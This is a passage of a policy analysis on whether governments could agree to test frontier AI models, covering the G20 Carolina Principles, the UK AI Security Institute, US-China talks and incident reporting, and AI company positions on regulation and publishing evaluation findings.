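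In September 2026 all G20 members, including Britain, China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding American guidelines against creating new government bodies to regulate AI. The guidelines do encourage governments and companies to work together on vetting new technology. An agreement that relied on existing institutes and voluntary tests could therefore be consistent with the guidelines, but one that created an international inspectorate could not.

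Britain has not asked for much compulsion either. In October, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. The government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). That order weakens its position, because it would be asking other countries to guarantee access that its own law does not require.

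Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, has said that Britain is well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. China may disagree, because the institute recruits from British intelligence and works with American agencies, which gives Beijing little reason to treat it as neutral.

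### The talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said at the time that he particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September the two leaders added a channel for reporting AI incidents, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

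On 10 November, before another meeting between the leaders in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not propose that either country test the other's models. The exchange could still help each government understand the other's results, but the governments would probably keep their test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to answer them.

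The incident channel would need some of the same arrangements as a testing agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and could use their existing safety institutes as contacts. This would give the institutes a reason to talk regularly without either having to hand over a model.

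Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. China believes it can catch up, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. Both governments support talking about risks, but neither has publicly offered the other access to an unreleased model.

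### What the AI companies want

The companies don't agree on how much governments should do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". IBTimes UK reported that in a second essay, in November, he proposed principles for legislation that include testing, auditing, independent evaluators and ways to manage the speed of development. These principles would support outside testing, but as reported they don't include testing by foreign governments.

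Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia backed the American call for light regulation at the G20 meeting that endorsed the Carolina Principles. Huang argued that companies, not public officials, should be responsible for making their products safe. A testing agreement would have to bind companies that hold this view as well as those that invite evaluators to test their models.

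An agreement would also have to settle who controls the findings. At the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but a foreign government that had negotiated a right to test would want the agreement to specify what it could publish.
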